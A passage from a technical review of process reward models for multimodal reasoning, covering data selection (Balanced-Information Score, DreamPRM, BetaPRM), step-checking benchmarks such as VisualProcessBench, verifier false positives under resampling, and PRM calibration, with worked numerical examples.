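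Picking solutions with low success shares brings in more errors, but also many false "correct" labels on steps that only one or two continuations rescued. Picking only the most reliable labels did worse than chance, because it favours solutions in which nothing goes wrong. The Balanced-Information Score combines the two requirements:

BIS = (p(1 − p) + α) × R.

Here p is the share of a solution's steps with the label "correct", and R is the average success share of those steps. If no step has that label, R is 1. The constant α, set to 0.05, keeps the score above zero when all the steps have the same label.

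One of their examples asks where a straight line crosses the x-axis. The first four of ten steps set up the equations correctly, with success shares of 0.875, 0.875, 0.9375 and 0.875. The fifth step turns −6 = 2a − 10 into a = 3, when a should be 2, and no continuation succeeds from there on. So p = 0.4, R = 0.891 and the score is (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.05) × 0.891 = 0.258, close to the maximum of 0.30. Other kinds of solution score much lower:

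| Solution | p | R | BIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line problem | 0.40 | 0.891 | 0.258 |
| Every continuation succeeds from every step | 1 | 1 | 0.050 |
| No continuation succeeds from any step | 0 | 1 | 0.050 |
| Geometry problem with one success in 16 on six of nine steps | 0.67 | 0.0625 | 0.017 |

The theory behind the score treats the PRM as a logistic regression. If an ideal judge would give a step probability q of being correct, the expected squared size of its training gradient is proportional to q(1 − q). This is 0.25 for a step with q = 0.5 and about 0.05 for one with q = 0.95, so the PRM learns little from a step that is obviously right. If labels are wrong at random with probability η, the expression becomes (1 − 4η)q(1 − q) + η. At η = 0.1, the useful q(1 − q) term shrinks by 40% and noise adds a constant 0.1. This analysis is rough because it assumes that errors are equally likely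 in both directions, while the lenient hard label mostly errs towards "correct".

The score also depends on where an error falls. If every step before the fatal error is labeled "correct" and every later step is labeled "incorrect", p(1 − p) is largest when the error comes halfway through. A solution that misreads the image in its first step and never recovers has no "correct" labels, so it scores 0.05 and will often be left out. A solution with a harmless misreading, like the swapped bars in the umbrella chart, also scores about 0.05. Leaving out the second solution at least keeps a false label out of the training data, but when either solution is left out, the PRM can't learn from it to spot the misreading.

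Li and colleagues kept the highest-scoring solutions within each source and trained on them once:

| Share of data | InternVL2.5-8B, random | InternVL2.5-8B, BIS | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, random | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, BIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63.3 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 64.4 |
| 10% | 62.9 | 65.5 | 62.0 | 64.6 |
| 25% | 63.4 | 65.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 64.0 | 65.0 | 64.5 | 65.0 |
| 100% | 65.1 | – | 65.6 | – |

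Training InternVL2.5-8B on the tenth of the data that BIS ranked highest matched training it on the full set. Qwen2.5-VL-7B needed about a quarter. BIS convincingly beat random selection, winning all 12 comparisons (six sizes for each model). It is unclear whether BIS ever beats the full set, because there are no repeated runs and changing α to 0.02 or 0.08 moved the score by 0.6 points, more than the gap between the best tenth and the full set.

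BIS also helped with choosing answers. InternVL2.5-8B averaged 32.5% accuracy over four benchmarks with a single solution per question. When a PRM chose among 16 solutions, average accuracy was 37.0% with a PRM trained on the full data, 37.1% with one trained on a random quarter and 38.4% with one trained on the BIS quarter. The experiment has no voting baseline.

These savings apply to training, not labelling. Someone must still sample 16 continuations for each of the 3.17 million steps, about 51 million in total, before BIS can rank the solutions. The method is useful for developers who train many PRMs on existing labels.

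### Weights or selection?

Nobody appears to have compared the two approaches directly. Li and colleagues cite both DreamPRM papers but don't include either method in their experiments, and the main tests in their paper barely overlap with those in the DreamPRM papers.

| | DreamPRM-1.5 | Balanced-Information Score |
|---|---|---|
| Extra data needed | About 1,200 meta examples with known answers | None beyond the stored success counts |
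| Training | 150,000 iterations, about 72 hours on one A100 | 110 updates instead of 1,100 for a tenth of the data |
| Can adapt to a particular policy model or subject | Yes | No |
| Tested on human step labels | No | Yes |
| Best result | 3.2 points above voting on MMMU | A tenth of the data matches the full set |

For a developer who already has Monte Carlo labels, selection is the better place to start because it requires almost no extra resources and its main result is based on human judgements of steps. Learned weights make more sense if the developer also has about a thousand questions that closely resemble the intended use, as Cao and Xie had for MMMU.

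The DreamPRM-1.5 results partly support using less data. Its best version used an initial 20,000 examples and then about 10,000 weighted ones, while VisualPRM, with 400,000 solutions, scored four points lower on MMMU. BIS leaves each source's share of the data unchanged, so a developer could also combine the methods by using BIS to pick solutions within each source and then learning weights between sources.

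The success counts could also partly explain DreamPRM's domain weights. In the data that Li and colleagues used, the average success share is 0.94 for AI2D, which had the lowest domain weight, and 0.76 for FigureQA, which had one of the highest. FigureQA also supplies many mixed solutions with reliable labels, which would make it useful despite its yes-or-no questions. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because DreamPRM gave M3CoT about twice the weight of IconQA even though their averages are nearly equal, at 0.88 and 0.89.

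A PRM can learn how reliable its labels are, as an alternative to discarding the unreliable ones. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, May 2026) introduced BetaPRM, which predicts a success probability μ and a concentration κ for each step. A higher κ means less uncertainty about μ. The uncertainty of the score is √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)), so for μ = 0.75 it is 0.25 when κ = 2 and 0.09 when κ = 20. The selector then lowers the rank of solutions with many uncertain steps.

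In best-of-16 selection, BetaPRM beat a standard PRM trained on the same data by 1.3 to 3.4 points, depending on the base model. At least for InternVL2.5-8B, this gain is larger than the one BIS achieved in its own best-of-16 test. However, BetaPRM was compared with a weaker baseline, because the standard PRM learned from soft labels, which had done worse than hard labels in the earlier study's step-judging test.

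### Adding new subjects

Neither weighting nor selecting examples can make up for subjects that are missing from a PRM's training data. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested PRMs trained on mathematics in text-only reasoning, using weighted voting, in which each solution's vote counts in proportion to its PRM score. The best of these PRMs beat ordinary voting by 4.8 points in mathematics, but by only 0.3 in philosophy and 0.2 in history.

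Zeng and colleagues then made training data from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level questions in 14 subjects. One language model wrote 16 solutions per question, and a larger one, which was also given the correct answer, looked for the first bad step in each. This produced 84,098 labelled solutions. The researchers checked 90 of them by hand and estimated that about 75% of the labels were right. The labelling depended heavily on giving the larger model the correct answer and definitions of good and bad steps. Without them, it approved only 7% of the checked solutions it had originally judged correct, compared with 83% agreement before.

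In law, fine-tuning a mathematics PRM on this data raised its lead over voting to 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for a leading mathematics PRM. The training and test questions came from the same benchmark, so the PRM might have just learned the format. To check, Zeng and colleagues trained one PRM on only the mathematics questions and another on an equally large random sample from all subjects. The PRM trained on the mixed sample did better even in mathematics, which suggests that variety itself helps. Adding 73,829 planted errors made no significant difference.

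*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes a similar approach that uses automatically generated planning problems, whose steps come with precise graded rewards. The new data worked best when combined with existing mathematics datasets, which have more natural and varied reasoning. For images, the closest equivalent is the program-drawn scenes that Gui and colleagues used to train RelPRM.

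## How well do the models find wrong steps?

Most of the results so far measure a PRM by the answers it picks. VisualProcessBench, which Wang and colleagues released with VisualPRM in March 2025, measures how well a PRM judges individual steps. It contains 2,866 solutions by four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, QvQ-72B-Preview and InternVL2.5-78B. Annotators marked 16,585 of the 26,950 steps as correct, 7,691 as incorrect and 2,674 as neutral, meaning that the step adds no reasoning or information. Scores exclude the neutral steps.

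The annotators marked every error, whereas PRM800K's annotators stopped at the first. Wang and colleagues chose this approach because a model may notice a mistake and correct it, and the steps after the correction may be sound. In one example, a model has to arrange the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5 into two numbers with the largest possible sum. It chooses 54 and 32, although 52 + 43 is larger. The annotators marked this choice and the final answer as incorrect, but the addition 54 + 32 = 86 as correct. By this convention, step 2 of the first umbrella solution would be correct, because the subtraction is valid.

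### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

About two-thirds of the scored steps are correct, so a checker can be accurate without finding any errors. Suppose people have marked 70 of 100 steps as correct and 30 as incorrect, and a checker gives these verdicts:

| | Correct steps | Incorrect steps |
|---|---|---|
| Checker approves | 56 | 18 |
| Checker rejects | 14 | 12 |

The checker is right about 68 steps. If it had approved everything, it would have been right about 70.

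Wang and colleagues therefore use macro-F1, which gives correct and incorrect steps equal weight. The F1 for incorrect steps is twice the number of errors the checker found, divided by the number of steps it rejected plus the number that are incorrect. Here that is 2 × 12 / (26 + 30) = 0.43. The F1 for correct steps is 2 × 56 / (74 + 70) = 0.78. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.603, which papers usually write as 60.3. A checker that approves every step gets an F1 of 0.82 on correct steps and 0 on incorrect ones, for a macro-F1 of 41.2.

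On VisualProcessBench, random guessing scores 50.0 if it labels steps "correct" as often as the human annotators did. In the original tests, GPT-4o scored 60.3, the same as the checker above, while VisualPRM scored 62.0 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 62.3. InternVL2.5-8B had an F1 of 76.8 on correct steps but 19.2 on incorrect ones, for an average of 48.0. These two F1 scores imply that it rejected about 13% of both correct and incorrect steps, so its rejections gave almost no information about which steps were wrong.

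### Scores since 2025

Later scores are higher, but not by much:

| Checker | Type | Score | Date of paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRPRM | PRM with written analysis | 69.2 | August 2025, since revised |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with EVPV | General model plus extracted facts | 68.6 | March 2026 |
| EVPV-PRM | PRM plus extracted facts | 67.5 | March 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General model | 67.1 | March 2026 |
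| RelPRM | PRM | 66.2 | November 2026 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-vision | General model | 62.8 | March 2026 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | General model | 58.5 | March 2026 |

A model can score near the top of this table and still miss half of all errors. In the 100-step example, a checker that found 15 of the 30 errors and wrongly rejected 10 of the 70 correct steps would score 68.7.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 60.5 in tests by Wang and colleagues but 57.2 in *Grounding the Score*. InternVL2.5-8B without PRM training scored 48.0 in Wang and colleagues' tests but 52.3 in tests by Li and colleagues. Differences of three or four points can therefore come from the set-up alone, such as the wording of the prompt or the cut-off above which a step counts as correct. Gui and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.8. Because VisualPRM's training labels are lenient, a cut-off of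 0.5 might count too many steps as correct.

The general models in the table date from 2025. Gui and colleagues also compared against no newer ones in November 2026, and they left out Gemini 2.5 Pro and EVPV-PRM, which had both scored higher than RelPRM. Current frontier models probably do better, but a model that solves problems well doesn't necessarily judge solutions well. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) tested whether models can tell if a robot is getting closer to finishing its task or further from it, over 700 episodes. The best specialised PRM had a macro-F1 of 77. GPT-5.4 scored 38 and 49 in two set-ups, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 58 and 35. Neither recognised more than 29% of the setbacks, while the best specialised PRM on this measure recognised 57%. Following a robot is a different task from checking written reasoning, so these figures are only a reason not to assume that newer general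 models have solved the problem.

### Other tests of step checking

A PRM can find errors well on one benchmark and poorly on another. On VisualProcessBench, VisualPRM scores 62.0 and Qwen-VL-PRM-7B, which Ong and colleagues trained on perception labels, scores 58.6. But VisualPRM does worse than Qwen-VL-PRM-7B on RelProcessBench, Gui and colleagues' benchmark of program-drawn scenes.

RelProcessBench has 24,300 images and 384,516 labelled steps. It covers 16 kinds of visual relation, such as whether one shape contains another or which route through a network is shortest. VisualPRM scored 67.3 on comparisons of size or number but only 52.3 on claims about order, barely better than guessing. MM-PRM and URSA-RM, two PRMs trained for multimodal mathematics, scored 50.3 overall. The drawings are much simpler than photographs or real charts, so a model that scores low on them is unlikely to do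 better on crowded pictures, but a high score is weaker evidence of how a model would do there.

A checker that solves the problem itself, as VRPRM may do, can reject wrong solutions without finding the mistake. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) describes a test in which checking the final answer is not enough. The judge has to prefer a clean solution over a version with one planted flaw and a final answer that is still right. The flaw is a misreading of the image, a logical fallacy or a slip such as a wrong unit. The test covers cases like the first umbrella solution, which has swapped bars but a correct answer.

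Two further benchmarks from 2025 are ViLBench, which tests judgments of reasoning steps, and VLRMBench, which also covers other abilities of multimodal reward models.

### Do better error-finders choose better answers?

Models that are much better at finding wrong steps are also better at choosing correct solutions. In tests by Wang and colleagues, InternVL2.5-78B without PRM training scored 52.6 on VisualProcessBench and chose a correct solution from eight 34.2% of the time. The advantage-based PRM reached 55.0 and 37.4%, and VisualPRM reached 62.0 and 41.1%.

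Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, found the same order on both measures for four PRMs built on InternVL3-8B. They trained each one three times and averaged the results. The selection figures are averages over four benchmarks, with 16 solutions per question:

| Method | VisualProcessBench | Selection, InternVL3-8B solutions | Selection, Qwen3-VL-8B solutions | Brier score |
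|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | – | 54.32% | 52.19% | – |
| Standard PRM | 59.79 | 54.96% | 52.24% | 0.209 |
| DreamPRM | 60.69 | 55.58% | 52.30% | 0.230 |
| BetaPRM | 60.83 | 55.65% | 52.35% | 0.225 |
| BayesianPRM | 62.23 | 56.50% | 53.05% | 0.173 |

The gap between DreamPRM and BetaPRM is well within the variation between training runs, so only the top and bottom places are informative.

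These figures are also an independent test of DreamPRM's method, with repeated runs, which the original experiments lacked. DreamPRM was 0.9 points better than the standard PRM at finding wrong steps. This lead is about three standard errors, although three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard error. Its advantage in choosing answers was 0.6 points with one policy model and almost nothing with the other, compared with two points in the original paper. Most of the 0.6 came from MathVision, where it led by 2.2 points. The training set here was far larger than the original, which may explain the smaller benefit, but the base model and policy models also differed.

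The Brier score in the last column measures how well a PRM predicts success. It is the average squared difference between the PRM's score for a step and the share of 16 continuations from that step that reach the right answer, so lower is better. DreamPRM had the worst Brier score of the four, yet it beat the standard PRM at both other tasks. Selecting a solution depends on the order of the scores, so their absolute level can be wrong without changing which solution is chosen.

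Scores can be at the wrong level because of a mismatch between policy models. If the model that produced the training labels succeeds from a step 80% of the time and a weaker model succeeds 50% of the time, a PRM that learned its labels perfectly will still score that step 0.3 too high for the weaker model. Qiao and colleagues designed BayesianPRM to score steps more cautiously. It attaches 20 small output networks, called scoring heads, to one vision-language model. Another small network estimates how reliable each head is for the current step. The system then multiplies each head's weight by e^(−r/0.05), where r is the head's score, and rescales the weights to sum to one. If two equally reliable heads give 0.9 and 0.7, the lower score gets 98% of the weight and the combined score is 0.704.

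Among PRMs of similar skill, the link between finding errors and choosing answers is much weaker. In the paper that introduced BetaPRM, Li and colleagues trained standard PRMs and BetaPRMs on four base models, and had all of them choose from the same 16 solutions per question. The gains are in percentage points over a single solution, averaged over four benchmarks:

| Base model | Standard PRM, VisualProcessBench | Standard PRM, gain | BetaPRM, VisualProcessBench | BetaPRM, gain |
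|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 60.69 | 7.00 | 61.85 | 8.46 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 61.54 | 4.58 | 60.97 | 7.95 |
| InternVL3-14B | 61.90 | 7.75 | 61.90 | 9.04 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.23 | 6.45 | 62.91 | 9.11 |

The standard PRM built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B was slightly better at finding errors than the one built on InternVL3-14B, which has twice as many parameters, but its gain from selecting answers was 1.3 points smaller. The correlation between error-finding and this gain is zero across the four standard PRMs and 0.87 across the four BetaPRMs. Both correlations are weak evidence, because each group has only four models and their scores on VisualProcessBench differ by two points or less. A developer who chose a PRM for its one-point lead on VisualProcessBench could easily get the one that is worse at selecting answers.

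For InternVL2.5-8B, BetaPRM found fewer errors than the standard PRM but gained 3.4 points more in selection. This is partly because the selector also used BetaPRM's estimates of its own uncertainty, which aren't used when simply labeling a step correct or incorrect.

RelPRM's gains over VisualPRM were also uneven. On WeMath questions, it was 4.6 points better at finding errors and 5.4 points better at choosing answers. On MathVision, it was 4.8 points better at finding errors but 0.3 points worse at choosing answers. In the data-efficiency study, training on the full set instead of a random quarter made a PRM better at finding errors but not at choosing answers.

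### Why the two abilities can come apart

VisualProcessBench compares every step with one fixed cut-off, while a selector only compares solutions to the same question. Suppose a PRM gives these scores to the deciding step in four solutions:

| | Sound step | Wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Hard question | 0.60 | 0.40 |

With a cut-off of 0.8, the PRM accepts the wrong step in the easy question and rejects the correct step in the hard one, so it misclassifies half the steps. But when it is used to choose between the steps within each question, it picks the correct one both times. PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels are prone to this pattern because their scores reflect the difficulty of the question as well as the quality of the step.

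A PRM that judges every step correctly can also be poor at selecting solutions. For example, a ten-step solution might make three mistakes, correct them and reach the right answer. If the PRM gives every sound step 1 and every wrong step 0, this solution's mean score is 0.7. Another ten-step solution that goes wrong only in its last step gets 0.9, so it would be selected instead. Using only the last step's score would select the right solution. Changing how step scores are combined altered VisualPRM's selection accuracy by several points, but it can't affect a score on VisualProcessBench, which judges each step separately.

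### How far to trust the human labels

Wang and colleagues had university-educated annotators label the steps and let them skip questions they didn't understand. They divided the solutions into ten batches, checked about 10% of each and sent back any batch in which they found errors. They don't report how often two annotators would agree on a step's label, so it is unclear how close to 100 a perfect checker could score.

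At least one of their printed examples looks mislabelled. A table lists house sales in eight cities, and the question asks for the range. The solution explains that the range is the maximum minus the minimum, finds 97 and 81 in the table, and answers 16. These steps all appear to be right, but each is labelled "incorrect". The annotators could see the reference answer, so a wrong reference may have misled them. If such cases are common, models lose points for correctly accepting valid steps.

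The solutions also come from older models. Newer models write longer reasoning and recheck more of it, so their mistakes may be of different kinds and are probably harder to spot. Only 267 of the 2,866 solutions answer questions from MMMU, which covers many subjects. The rest answer questions from four mathematics benchmarks, so a good score is weak evidence that a PRM can check reasoning about medical scans or engineering drawings.

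All five source benchmarks also serve as tests of answer selection, including in the VisualPRM and RelPRM papers. A PRM that suits these kinds of question can do well at both finding wrong steps and selecting answers, which may make the two abilities look more closely linked than they are. However, the selection tests mostly use solutions from weaker policy models such as InternVL2.5-8B, and this difference makes the link look weaker. A research group could measure the link directly by having people label the steps of the same candidate solutions that the PRM chooses among, using questions from a benchmark that played no part in developing the PRM.

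## Does picking answers by step scores make reasoning more reliable?

The claim that PRMs make reasoning more reliable could mean any of four things:

- more of the final answers are right;
- the chosen solutions have sound steps;
- a low score warns that an answer may be wrong;
- the benefit carries over to new models and subjects.

The first has much more evidence behind it than the other three.

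### Are more of the final answers right?

Wang and colleagues had VisualPRM choose among eight solutions per question from each of six open policy models. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks, and the gain on one of them, MMMU, were:

| Policy model | One solution | Chosen by VisualPRM | Average gain (points) | Gain on MMMU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V2.6-8B | 29.5% | 37.5% | 8.0 | 7.0 |
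| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.4% | 45.1% | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 32.8% | 41.2% | 8.4 | 4.0 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 36.9% | 45.8% | 8.9 | 3.2 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 44.4% | 50.7% | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 46.0% | 51.9% | 5.9 | 0.7 |

Accuracy rose for all six models on every benchmark, 42 comparisons in total, so chance can't explain the pattern. The models belong to three families, but four are versions of InternVL2.5, which also generated the solutions in VisualPRM's training data.

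Part of each gain comes from having eight solutions instead of one, so voting is a fairer baseline:

| Solutions | InternVL2.5-8B: voting | ORM | PRM | MiniCPM-V2.6: voting | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 38.8% | 39.7% | 41.2% | 33.2% | 35.8% | 37.5% |
| 32 | 41.0% | 40.0% | 42.7% | 34.5% | 37.0% | 39.9% |
| 128 | 40.9% | 39.7% | 44.0% | 35.5% | 38.2% | 40.4% |

With eight solutions, voting alone achieved most of the gain that InternVL2.5-8B got from the process reward model (PRM), but less than half of the gain that MiniCPM got. For InternVL2.5-8B, the PRM's lead over voting grew from 2.4 points with eight solutions to 3.1 with 128, and its lead over the outcome reward model (ORM) grew from 1.5 points to 4.3.

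For both models, the PRM also did better with 8 solutions than voting did with 128. A developer who pays for every solution may care more about this than about the PRM's lead when both methods use the same number of solutions.

MiniCPM's gain over a single solution is less certain than its gain over voting. Voting lowered its accuracy from 60.8% to 58.9% on MathVista but raised it from 18.9% to 31.5% on MathVerse-VO. These uneven effects suggest that some single-solution scores came from a different set-up, and Wang and colleagues did take some of their results from a public leaderboard. InternVL2.5-8B doesn't have this problem, since random choices among its eight solutions scored 33.0%, almost the same as its single-solution score.

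DynaMath, one of the seven benchmarks, tests reliability directly by presenting each question in several variants. Under the measure Wang and colleagues used, a model gets credit only if it answers every variant correctly. For InternVL2.5-8B, voting beat the PRM on DynaMath at every number of solutions tested from 8 to 128. At 128, voting scored 22.6% and the PRM scored 19.4%. For MiniCPM, the PRM beat voting at four of the five numbers tested. The PRM's advantage in average accuracy therefore doesn't always extend to consistency.

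Similarity between training and test data may also help VisualPRM. At least nine of the datasets its training questions came from, including ChartQA and Geometry3K, are also sources of MathVista. This overlap can't explain most of the improvement, because InternVL2.5-8B gained only 4 points on MathVista but 13 on each of MathVerse-VO and WeMath.

Results are less favourable when the verifier isn't a trained PRM. Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues (2025), in *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning*, compared several ways to spend more computation on a question. Their MathVista results were:

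| Policy model | One reasoned solution | Best-of-N | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.7% | 75.4% | 79.6% |
| Mulberry-8B | 62.1% | 64.5% | 70.6% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 63.0% | 66.4% | 73.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84.8% | 85.8% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.9% | 72.5% | 68.2% |

According to the paper's abstract, external verification is the most reliable method for open models, but voting beat best-of-N by four to seven points for all three open models here. The scoring rule may partly explain this. In the version that Ahmadpour and colleagues describe, an answer's score is the average over all solutions that reach it, so an answer that appears six times with an average of 0.7 loses to one that appears once with 0.75. The rule therefore ignores how often an answer appears, which is the information voting uses. The percentages are also consistent with a sample of only 211 questions,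 which would give each score a standard error of about three points.

On MMMU, Ahmadpour and colleagues used Gemini 2 as the verifier. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 38.1% to 47.1%, two points above voting, but lowered the scores of Mulberry-8B and InternVL2.5-8B by about two points each. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 61.4% with a single solution of its own, so a user with access to it would do better using its answers than having it check Qwen's.

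### Why can't more samples make up for an imperfect verifier?

Suppose a model solves a question 25% of the time, and each wrong solution has a 2% chance of getting a higher verifier score than every right one. Eight samples contain six wrong solutions on average, and the chance that at least one of them outscores every right solution is 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11%. With 128 samples, 96 are wrong on average, and that chance rises to 86%. The chance that the samples include a right solution rises only from 90% to nearly 100%, so the additional samples make the verifier much less likely to pick a right answer.

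VisualPRM had no weakness this severe, since its average accuracy kept rising as the number of solutions grew to 128. When the ORM picked among InternVL2.5-8B's solutions, accuracy fell from 40.4% with 64 solutions to 39.7% with 128, which could be noise or an early sign of this problem.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied a different way to use a verifier. Instead of ranking a fixed set of solutions, the verifier accepts or rejects each one separately, and the model keeps trying until the verifier accepts one or the attempts run out. Let p be the chance that a solution is right, t the chance that the verifier accepts a right solution, and f the false-positive rate, the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An accepted solution is then right with probability

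pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. More attempts make the verifier more likely to accept at least one solution, but they don't make an accepted solution more likely to be right.

Take a verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, and a test of 50 easy questions with p = 0.5 and 50 hard ones with p = 0.05. An accepted solution is right 90% of the time on an easy question but only 32% of the time on a hard one. The expected results, rounded, are:

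| Attempts allowed | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 7 | 68 | 18 |
| 4 | 49 | 20 | 30 | 29 |
| 16 | 60 | 36 | 4 | 24 |
| 64 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 22 |

Accuracy can't exceed 61%, however many attempts the model gets. The share of answers that are wrong also rises, from 23% with one attempt to 39% with 64, with the same verifier. The model answers the easy questions in a few attempts, so later attempts mostly add answers to hard questions, where most accepted solutions are wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the best limit is four attempts. If it does four times as much harm, even one attempt does more harm than good overall.

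Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in programming. They used the ordinary tests of HumanEval, a set of coding problems, as the verifier, and a much larger set of tests to check which accepted programs worked. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. Weaker models also had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted. For some, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on its first attempt, so no number of attempts would have let them match it.

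A stricter cut-off would help if it reduced f by a larger factor than t. But many wrong solutions to an image question may share one misreading of the image. If the verifier accepts that misreading, further samples mostly repeat the same error, and voting fails in the same way.

### Do the chosen solutions have sound steps?

The most direct evidence comes from text-only mathematics. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read selected solutions that reached the right answer. The readers counted a solution as flawed if it skipped an essential step, made a logical or calculation error, or misunderstood a concept. They could ignore small slips that didn't affect the answer. In one flawed solution, the model calculated ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 as about 3.318 instead of about 3.847, and still reached the right answer.

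A 72-billion-parameter ORM chose some of the solutions from complete attempts, and a 7-billion-parameter PRM guided the search for the others step by step. In both cases, accuracy was lower when people checked the reasoning as well as the answer, and the gap remained as the number of samples grew. Flawed reasoning was more common on harder questions. It was also more common with Llama-3.1-70B, a general-purpose model, than with a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics.

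Selection did remove some flawed solutions. Wang, Yang and colleagues measured pass@N, which counts a question as solved if any sample has the right answer. Flawed reasoning was more common among these successes than among the ORM's choices. The usual gap between a selector and pass@N therefore overstates how many good solutions the selector missed.

The study doesn't compare a PRM, an ORM and voting on the same solutions, so it can't show whether step scores help. Uesato and colleagues made that comparison between a PRM and an ORM in 2022, and the difference in trace error was within the noise.

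The PRM's training labels could affect how many flawed solutions it rejects. As a rough illustration, suppose 20 of 100 solutions with right answers contain a wrong step, and a PRM rejects some of those 20 but none of the sound ones. The Qwen team's PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's sampled labels found the wrong step in 3.8% of such flawed solutions, which would reduce their share of the remaining solutions only from 20% to 19.4%. The PRM trained on human labels found it in 38.2%, which would reduce the share to 13.4%. Either PRM could score well at best-of-N, because all 100 answers are right.

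*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* warns that PRMs optimised only for best-of-N drift towards judging final answers instead of reasoning. Because the test scores only final answers, a selector gains nothing by rejecting a right answer that contains a false step, and it loses a point if the solution it picks instead is wrong.

VisualPRM, DreamPRM, VRPRM and Qwen-VL-PRM have all been tested on choosing solutions to image questions, but the published tests check only the final answers of the chosen solutions. They don't measure whether those solutions describe the images correctly.

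*Beyond Final Answers* (2026) introduces the CRYSTAL benchmark and compares the steps of 20 multimodal models with reference solutions. Every model was 1.2 to 5.3 times better at stating correct steps than at covering all the steps needed. Some solutions skipped necessary checks but still reached the right answer. A PRM scores only the steps that a model writes, so it cannot directly penalize a missing step.

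Conversely, many solutions followed a sound method but misread a value from the image, and these outnumbered solutions with perfect reasoning. A selector that could detect the misreading and reject these solutions would improve both the answers and the reasoning.

Long solutions also need very high step accuracy to be correct throughout. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), people checked 1,860 steps in solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for open-ended mathematics problems, and judged 58% of the steps correct. More than half of Claude's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. No PRM had selected these solutions, but they show that average step accuracy can be a poor guide to whether a whole solution is correct.

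### Does a low score warn of an error?

Picking the best of several solutions depends only on how the scores rank them, but warning a user that an answer may be wrong also depends on how high or low the scores are. A PRM is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the partial solutions it scores at 0.7 lead to a correct answer. Expected calibration error measures how far a model is from this. It is the average gap between the mean score and the actual success rate across groups of predictions with similar scores, weighted by group size.

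*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading small PRM for text mathematics, on solutions by six policy models. Its calibration error was between 0.10 and 0.28 on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and between 0.24 and 0.51 on the harder AIME competition. Most of the errors were overestimates, partly because the PRM can't adjust its scores for a weak policy model.

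The overestimates matter when a system uses scores to decide how much to sample. If each solution succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a chance C of at least one success is

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p).

For C = 99%, the formula gives 7 solutions when p = 0.5 and 44 when p = 0.1. Park and colleagues applied it with a maximum of 64 solutions. The PRM's scores were so high that the system generated about one solution per MATH500 question, even for Llama-3.2-1B, which solves only 23% of the questions in one attempt. Its accuracy stayed at 23%, whereas generating all 64 solutions would have raised it to 48%.

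They then retrained the PRM's output layer to predict a range for p, using continuations sampled from each policy model on 500 training questions. For the low end of the range, the training loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an equal underestimate. With the new estimates, the system generated about 41 solutions per question for Llama-3.2-1B and reached 46%.

After this retraining, calibration error on AIME fell below 0.10 for all six models, but a useful warning must also separate the solutions that will fail from those that will succeed. For Llama-3.2-1B the error fell to 0.004, but that model solves only 0.4% of AIME questions, so a predictor that always returned a number near zero would do about as well. Park and colleagues point out that calibration error can reward a predictor that gives every question the same score.

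*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) still describes leading PRMs as often poorly calibrated and too optimistic. Its method learns the whole distribution of likely success rates instead of a few points on it, and it substantially improved calibration for PRMs that already ranked solutions well. Recalibration can correct scores that are too high or too low, but it helps much less if the PRM can't tell good steps from bad ones.

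*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) attributes PRMs' overly high scores partly to their training data. Even a failed solution usually contains several correct steps before the first serious error, so correct labels outnumber incorrect ones. PRMs trained on such data tend to give high scores to wrong steps that sound plausible. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a step is correct, though a low score may still be a useful sign of an error.

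Uesato and colleagues gave the best demonstration in 2022 that low scores can be a useful sign of wrong answers. When they skipped grade-school problems whose answers scored low, they got far fewer errors on the rest. Park and colleagues mention that a model could respond "I don't know" when scores are low, but they didn't test this.

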